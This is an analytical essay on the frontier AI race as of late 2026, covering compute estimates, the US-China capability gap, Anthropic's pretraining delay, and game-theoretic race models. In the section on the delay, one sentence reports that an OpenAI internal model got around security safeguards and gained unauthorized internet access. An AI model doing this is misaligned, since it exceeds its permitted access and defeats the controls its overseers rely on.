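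The mistake about Claude is easy to understand, because the public evidence fitted two different estimates. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes in public, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He explains in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that his guess depended on assumptions about Anthropic's profit margins and how fully it used its chips. After the disclosure, he changed several of these assumptions and cut his hardware estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000.

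Others in the thread concluded that covert projects would be easier than they had thought and that monitoring big clusters would provide less protection. Nesov partly disagreed. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, and the strongest ones may have taken more than 10^26 operations. If the most dangerous capabilities still require very large runs, a large stock of hardware remains a useful warning sign. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers with very many chips are worth watching, though one with few chips may be closer to the frontier than observers would guess from its hardware.

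A developer's speed is even harder to infer from its hardware. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's pace to double, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. A rival who tracked only Anthropic's data centers would have seen no sign of the change.

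In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's loss record that the company's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders could not have measured this before because they had no such record. OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Satellite images might therefore have given some warning of the acceleration, but they could not have shown how much the research contributed.

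The figure of seven does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster. Mowshowitz noted that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress in that period came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Loss doesn't measure that progress. The recent fall in loss looks steep partly because it follows a period in which OpenAI improved its models by other means.

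IT之家 reports that Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to show that a model's loss can misrepresent its capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, and o3 was almost identical at 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 for capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Ranking the four by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was clearly the most capable. Loss is therefore a better guide than hardware to one part of a developer's progress, but it can mislead about overall progress.

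### The deployment lag

The deployment lag is the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to see it. METR's November report is the best evidence that this lag is substantial. It covers three unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October, so the oldest had existed for at least three months by November. Some of that time may have gone into testing and further training, so the lag does not prove that Anthropic was hiding a finished product.

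Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in its pace when it released Haiku 5.5. METR included benchmark scores from newer internal models, which raised the estimate to 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae. METR gave a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3, and cautioned that these benchmarks cover easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

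The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with that uncertainty. The internal models mattered because, with public models alone, a skeptic could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in public scores in April, on three of four measures, but credited it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That explanation was consistent with either a single improvement in method or a lasting increase in speed.

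Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a lag. The last point on its loss chart is an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report avoids comparing the companies, so none of them could learn from it who was ahead. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. During those months, its rivals could not have learned the size of that lead from anything on sale. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain.

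Competitors learned less from METR's access than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. They learned how fast Anthropic was progressing but not how it was doing so, and they had to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

Among American companies, the lead in released models changes too quickly to state in months. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with 65 points, Tom's Hardware reported. The rankings depend heavily on which company released a model last. Amodei's "several-month" figure for Mythos refers to a model that was not yet generally available, and it comes from the company that built it. The companies' best internal models matter more for judging who is ahead, but no outside estimate of the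 leads between them is nearly as good as the public rankings, which cover only released models.

Analysts have studied the distance between the United States and China more closely. They usually measure how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Companies release models at intervals, so an American model has seldom had exactly that score. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 on September 1, and the best American score was 148 from January 1 and 153 from April 1. Counting from the weaker American model gives a gap of eight months, and counting from the stronger one gives five. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives almost seven. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitting smooth lines to both countries' scores for this reason.

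Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models using its capabilities index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, including two kept private so that developers could not train on them. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average gap because American companies hold back their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Other sources give the gap as a percentage of a score. They include *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report on an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence; Caixin Global (2026), which reports Stanford's AI Index; and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

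| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | About 8 months |
| ChinaTalk | Epoch's average, adjusted for unreleased models | About 9 months |
| Caixin Global | Top models, reported in April 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| ChinaTechNews | Model performance in June 2026 | 6 percent |
| China Daily | Top models, reported in October 2026 | About 3 percent |

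The percentages make the race look much closer than the months do, but both can be right. If the best models all score above 90 on an easy test, a three-point gap may represent most of a year's work. A harder test would show wider gaps between the same models. In November, about a month after China Daily's figure of 3 percent, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 28 percent below Fable 5.2. Anthropic had released a new model in between, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that slightly lowered Chinese scores.

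Some of the disagreement about whether China is catching up comes from when the assessments were made. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, when Axios described the gap as closing. The Korea Times reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released stronger models. Estimates of the gap in months vary less than the rankings, and most fall between six and nine. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that chip restrictions and better defenses against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

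The Institute for Progress estimated the gap from computing hardware. As ChinaTalk explains, leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch observes. The agreement is encouraging, but the 13-month figure assumes that compute still improves capability at historical rates, which Kaplan's disclosure gives reason to doubt. Evidence on the effect of distillation is also scarce.

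Better estimates may not settle the political argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observed that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind for a year, yet people still described China as about to win. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Even an exact lead in months can mislead, because it depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 index points, or four months, which implies that the frontier was gaining about 2 points a month. If the frontier sped up to 4 points a month, the same 8-point gap would be a lead of only two months, although the followers would be no closer in points. If the leaders stopped completely, the time needed to catch them would depend on the followers' speed. Followers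 gaining 1 point a month, without new American models to copy, would need eight months.

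## What one developer or state can do to change a rival's pace

A developer cannot order its rivals to slow down, but it can slow down itself and hope they follow its example, promise to stop if they stop, or share some of what it knows. A state can also keep chips from a rival's developers. How well these measures work depends on why the rival is hurrying.

### Why competing developers go too fast

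Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of excess speed. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. If there is none, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, worth three times as much. Each developer maximizes

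chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (B + prize × chance of winning it)

One cause is that the developers are competing for a prize. If all three arrived a month earlier, nobody's chances would change, but a single developer improves its chances by arriving a month before the others. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. The other cause, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a developer deciding alone ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two.

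The size of each cause depends on how much danger a delay removes. The hazard rate is the chance per month that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet, and adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard. V is the fall in cumulative hazard if all three developers take a month longer. One developer that delays alone lowers the cumulative hazard by only V/3. It loses 0.25 percent of its payoff because everything comes a month later, and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent. Under a rule that binds all three, no developer's chance of winning changes, so the delay is worthwhile once V reaches 0.25 percent.

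| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, each counting the harm to all | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
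| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest alone lowers it by 63. Gan therefore finds that the contest explains over 90 percent of the 69-point gap. But the contest's share depends on whether it is removed before or after the other cause, developers' failure to count the harm to everyone, because the two multiply each other's effects. If developers already count that harm, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders, and 44 percent when Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent.

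The contest's large share also comes partly from an assumption. Gan had no measurement of how much arriving early helps a company win, and chose the value that makes three developers spend half their computing power on capability. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other motives leave unexplained. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the other motives alone produce the assumed speed, even with no prize. Leaders who think the danger is that small would not slow down just because the contest ended.

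More competitors make each developer race harder, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller share of the total danger. This assumes that three developers together are no more dangerous than two moving at the same pace. If each new developer adds danger of its own, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, though the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

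### Slowing down alone

Suppose one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level that a common rule would set. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent as large as the one the same limit would produce if it bound all three developers.

The rivals respond so weakly because they are still competing with each other. With the slow developer nearly out of contention, each has about an even chance of the prize. A month's head start now shifts that chance slightly more than before, which gives each rival a reason to hurry. But each also expects to be richer, so the gain is smaller in proportion and it would lose more in a catastrophe. With Gan's numbers, the second effect is slightly larger, so the value of a month's head start falls from 2.5 percent of the payoff to about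 2.25 percent. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of the business, a modest slowdown by one developer would make the others speed up.

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep it, so none can treat a rival's slowdown as evidence of what that rival wants. Such evidence is the main way restraint could spread in an assurance game, and Lifland (2026) would rely on it between countries. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under this proposal, if China were determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

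The usual reply is that a careful developer does more good by staying in front. Roger Dearnaley put numbers on this in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If you think things have an 80 percent chance of going well when you build the technology quickly and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The argument is valid, but every developer can believe that it is the one with the 80 percent chance. It also leaves out the options between stopping and full speed.

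### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and its protection against theft of the model's weights before starting. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to the Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

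Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety-related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. If these employees stay in safety-related work, the transfers could slow Anthropic for longer than the delay itself. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Fable 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier, stayed on sale.

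Lifland's AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because research continued during the delay, so the January run can probably use better methods than a November run would have. The group estimates that Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a frontier model in capabilities research would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to four weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

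Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the forecasters' estimate, because a late product can lose customers even if the danger arrives at almost the same time. If that happened, Anthropic lost business while delaying the danger very little. It is unclear whether investors minded. The Times Leader reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

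Within hours, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which may have been a reply. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they did not offer to match Anthropic's delay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. So two leading developers slowed part of their work within three months, but each for its own reasons, and neither made its delay depend on the other's.

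Google appears to have announced no delay. An interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind from Hassabis in August, came out at the same time, so it was not a response to Amodei. Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo* reports that in the interview he called being at the frontier Google's first priority. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he credited the company's faster progress to AI that helps develop its successors. Five days is too short to judge whether a rival will follow, but nothing so far suggests a larger response than Gan's model predicts.

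### Whether the delay was real

Rivals could not confirm the delay, because all the dates come from Anthropic, so they had little reason to respond to it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders would not be able to distinguish that routine move from a sacrifice.

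There are some good replies besides the legal risk of a false statement in the October prospectus. Another commenter expected that an employee would expose a fake pause, and with more than 100 people changing jobs because of the new priorities, many would be able to notice one. A third thought that Anthropic would not ruin its reputation for so small a gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, which is when rivals would most need to trust the company.

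These replies make it likely that Anthropic moved a date. They are much weaker evidence that it is advancing more slowly than it otherwise would, which is what a rival needs to know when deciding whether to slow down. Even an embedded evaluator could not tell without having seen the November plan before Anthropic changed it. A promise made in advance, such as to start no pretraining run above a stated size before February, would be easier to check. When Fortune (2026) interviewed Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, about earlier slowdowns, he similarly asked for predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier instead of ad hoc decisions.

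### Setting an example

Anthropic's founders hoped to influence rivals without slowing down much. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them to keep up. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

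Embedded evaluators are the clearest recent example, since OpenAI made its promise to admit them on the same day as Anthropic. Mowshowitz praised both commitments but found that neither company was giving evaluators full employee access, because both have trade secrets to protect. The practice spread in a somewhat weaker form. The claim about recruits also rests on Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

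Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. Whether the safety gains justify the added speed depends on how much the copied practices reduce the danger, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. The method also favors practices that barely slow development, because talented researchers are probably more likely to join a company for its safety testing than for its willingness to delay a model.

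### Promising to stop if others do

A developer can avoid the risk of going first by pledging to slow down only if its rivals do too. If every developer is willing to slow down with the others but doubts that they are willing, such pledges could reassure them all. Anthropic's June proposal took this form. It cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

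This kind of pledge is weak because a company with no intention of slowing can also make it, as long as it expects somebody else to refuse. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's version "a pledge that never has to be kept" for this reason. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down. In its November statement, OpenAI asks every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence rather than lose control of it. A rival could sign this without changing anything it does because, as Tech Trenches notes, the statement sets no threshold, date or enforcement body.

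Rivals would learn more from a more specific pledge, even if it weren't binding. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, an objection that wouldn't apply if everyone joined. But he also opposes it because AI has great benefits and he thinks it can be built safely, and those objections would still apply. Rivals therefore can't tell how he would answer.

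### Sharing and withholding research

Publishing safety research is the way to help rivals in which a developer gives up the least, because it helps them avoid a disaster that would also harm the developer. But it can also speed rivals up. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive for everyone and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Developers that feel safer, however, raise their spending on capability from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. The extra spending cancels about a quarter of the benefit, which still leaves sharing well worthwhile.

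Gan concludes that if every developer published its discoveries about capability at once, all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. No one could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's work would also advance everyone's models together, bringing the shared rewards and the shared danger closer in the same proportion, so a developer deciding alone would weigh them as the whole group would.

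Actual open releases fall far short of this. A company that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and one that holds back its best methods can still win with them. Gan's result also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same papers. If one developer published everything while its competitors published nothing, it would give up its lead without removing their reason to hurry. Withholding methods, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report, slows followers but preserves the reward for getting ahead. A developer worried about both a close domestic competitor and a more distant foreign one may have no publication policy that slows both.

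### Joining the leader

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. A leading project that believed this promise would have less reason to fear that OpenAI would overtake it while it took precautions.

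In Gan's model, going from three racing developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, slightly more than if one developer slowed almost to a halt. This comparison overstates the clause's benefit, because a company that assisted the leader would contribute its chips and researchers, and the model leaves out that help.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise in its charter. At the end of 2026 it was competing with Anthropic and Google for first place, even though Amodei's forecast at Davos fell within the charter's two years. OpenAI could answer that Amodei was wrong about the date, or that Anthropic's values differ from its own. Since the charter leaves both judgments to OpenAI, a rival can't safely rely on the promise.

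### Denying chips

Export controls limit the chips that a rival's developers can buy, so they can slow even a developer that would ignore an example or a pledge. Gan's equations give a rough estimate of the effect. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to research, so a developer needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast. If a developer started with half the chips and its supply then grew at the usual rate, it would finish in about 22 months instead of 18. With a quarter of the chips, it would need almost 27 months. Controls that also slowed the growth of its supply would delay it further.

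The best sign that the controls work is a report that Zhipu postponed releases because it lacked advanced chips. Their effect on China's overall pace is less clear, because rented computing power, distillation and better algorithms can all make up for missing chips. Amodei wants tighter controls, and Mowshowitz supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

Amodei also sees denying chips to China as a way to make an American slowdown feasible, because a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. Dearnaley suspects that a longer lead is already having this effect, and that Anthropic felt able to delay its model partly because new defenses against distillation had made Chinese developers fall behind. But American companies that are still racing one another may use the extra time to get further ahead instead.

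Export controls can also make a rival less willing to cooperate. Amodei proposes that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and Chinese leaders could reasonably wonder whether a proposal to slow down together is another attempt to keep them behind. They might accept anyway if they thought the danger was great enough. States can also threaten to sabotage a rival's project, but that would create the same suspicion and a risk of war.

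## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which the danger can grow when teams learn how capable their rivals are, and even when they learn how capable they are themselves. The paper calls this an information hazard, a harm that comes from the spread of true information. The result is surprising because a developer that cannot tell how capable its rivals are may hurry for no reason, so we might expect rivals to take more care if they could see one another clearly.

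### When the best performer always wins

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

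A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by dropping precautions. If μ is 10, giving up all precautions makes up for only a small difference in capability. If μ is 0.5, a team with no capability could beat the most capable team possible by dropping its precautions if the other team kept its own.

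Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. It overtakes a rival that would have beaten it by less than ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance is worth ε × se/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has only added ε to the chance of disaster. That costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

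se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, the formula gives more than 1, and the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, e = 1, and μ = 2, it gives exactly 1, so there is no risk of disaster.

Now suppose capability is private information, so each team knows only its own. With the same numbers, each team sets its safety at half its capability. Suppose the rival does this, so its performance is also half its capability. To beat any rival with capability up to z, a team with capability x needs performance of z/2, which leaves it with safety of x − z/2. It then wins with probability z/2. A loss is worth nothing when e = 1, so the team's payoff is (x − z/2) × z/2. This is largest when z = x, so the team also chooses safety of x/2. The more capable of the two teams has an average capability of 4/3 and therefore average safety of 2/3, so the risk of disaster is 1/3.

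With public information, each team knows both teams' capabilities. When enmity (e) is 1, the weaker team has nothing to lose by giving up all its precautions, because defeat is as bad as a disaster. The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than its lead. When enmity is lower, losing to a careful rival is worth something, so the weaker team stops cutting precautions sooner, and the stronger team can raise its safety to its lead divided by e. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the lead is below 1 in three out of four races, and the average risk is 5/12.

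Openness does the most harm when two very capable teams are close together. Suppose their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If neither knows the other's capability, the stronger team assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.95, so the risk is 5 percent. If each knows the other's capability, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.1 and that its rival will drop its precautions to overtake it. The stronger team would prefer to keep its own precautions, but the rival could then win with even a modest cut, so it lowers its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent.

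For teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.4, openness helps. The stronger team takes a 25 percent risk when it doesn't know its rival's capability. Once it knows its lead is 1.1, it can be completely safe and still win. Whether public information is better or worse on average depends on how often each kind of race occurs and how much care teams would take without it.

| Risk of disaster | No information | Private information | Public information |
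|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When e and μ are both 0.5, public information is safer than private. Cutting corners is so effective that a team that doesn't know its rival's capability will do it however capable it is. Even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only one third. A team that knows its rival's capability can tell when it has a lead and use it to be safer. With a lead of 0.25, half the maximum, it chooses a safety level of one half.

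Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives in this model. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation, because AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 know a good deal about their own capability, so their choice is whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public. With five teams the choice makes almost no difference to the danger, because the leader usually has a rival close behind and expects one even when it can't see their capabilities.

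### When luck also matters

In this model, a team whose performance is better by a millionth is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this unrealistic because research depends partly on luck. In their version there are two states, and

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins with probability 0.525 when m = 1, which is close to a coin toss. At m = 10 the same lead wins with probability 0.73, and at m = 100 it is almost certain to win. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

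Decisiveness (m) has its greatest effect on states that know they are level. If one of them cuts its safety (s) by ε, its chance of winning rises from a half by about mε/4. Each unit of probability is worth se, so the gain is about mεse/4, while the added risk reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = 2/(me), though safety cannot exceed 1. With e = 1, level rivals take no risk at m = 1, an 80 percent risk at m = 10 and a 98 percent risk at m = 100.

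Disclosure therefore has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart stop cutting corners on safety, because the leader doesn't need to and the laggard gains little by it, while states that learn they are close drop nearly all precautions. In most models of conventional arms races, better information about rivals makes conflict less likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that in a race for a dangerous technology, either effect of disclosure can outweigh the other.

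Whether public information makes the race safer depends on decisiveness (m). Rivals that know they are level are far more reckless at m = 100 than at m = 10, because a small cut in safety could decide the race. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability is only a little more reckless, because there is probably a gap between them that a small cut wouldn't close. When decisiveness falls, the level rivals quickly become more cautious, while states without this information hardly change. The weak states among them take the most risk, and at low decisiveness they sometimes win by luck. Public information is therefore safer when decisiveness is low.

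In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is less dangerous than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. But the difference in danger does not keep growing as m rises. If luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases for these values. So even in this example, a very decisive race is not enough to make secrecy much safer.

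The earlier model also assumed that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's system contribute to the risk as well, and the danger rose under every kind of information. One reason is that losers tend to be less capable and to have cut more corners. The other is that each state's precautions protect it less, since its rival's system can also cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found no risk for two teams with no information, e = 1 and μ = 2. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each team halves its safety and the risk becomes 50 percent. This version is closer to the AI of 2026, since even an unreleased model can do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

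### Races for bombs, germs and missiles

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with past technology races. When the Manhattan Project began, American officials did not know how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some of the team stayed uneasy until the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to continue despite this risk partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress.

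Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to suggest that the United States investigate atomic weapons before Germany built them. Germany turned out to be far behind. Samuel Goudsmit, who led an American scientific intelligence mission there, told a Senate hearing that top German physicists had thought such weapons were a hundred years away, *Time* reported. Einstein later told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*.

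Better information might well have calmed the Americans early on. But by the end of 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had given up on a bomb, and Joseph Rotblat was one of very few scientists who left the Manhattan Project for that reason. The Trinity test took place two months after Germany surrendered. A project started out of fear of a rival may continue for other reasons. Disclosure would also have shown the Germans how well the American work was going, and they might have tried harder. According to Goudsmit, they believed the Allies were even further from a bomb than Germany was.

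The project also illustrates how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. Physicists were still publishing important results at the time. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues take much of this history from Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). They infer that states should be open about their capabilities early in a race, while luck still matters a lot, and that openness is more dangerous in the final stages.

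The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program in closed cities left off most maps. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said they favored performance over safety partly because the United States might catch up. In 1979, not 1982 as they write, a laboratory in the program released anthrax over Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The United States had publicly renounced biological weapons ten years earlier and had largely left the race, but Soviet officials apparently did not believe the announcement. A way for them to check it might have helped.

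Exaggerating a capability can be as harmful as hiding it. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and give up. The Americans could not check the claim and hurried to build missiles of their own. By 1961 they had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. This is the best historical case for openness, but the United States kept building even after learning that its rival was far behind, and it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

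The space race fits the opposite prediction, that close rivals hurry when they know each other's capability. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in full view of the world in October 1957. The American satellite program had been slow and a low priority for the government, but within four months the United States had launched a satellite too. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model. They make the model's two effects believable, but nobody can estimate m from them or tell how any of the races would have gone with different information.

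### When a laggard deploys early

In both models, the most reassuring discovery is that one side is far ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found an important exception. In its model, two states always know how well the other understands a new technology, and each state's understanding improves at unpredictable times. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. Waiting makes any given version safer, but the rival may deploy first and win.

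In an invented example, a laggard expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 60 percent chance of losing. Winning is worth e more than losing, and a disaster is worth 1 − e less than losing. The laggard deploys if 0.3e is more than 0.1(1 − e), which is true when e is above 0.25. If it had only a 2 percent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only if e were above 0.83.

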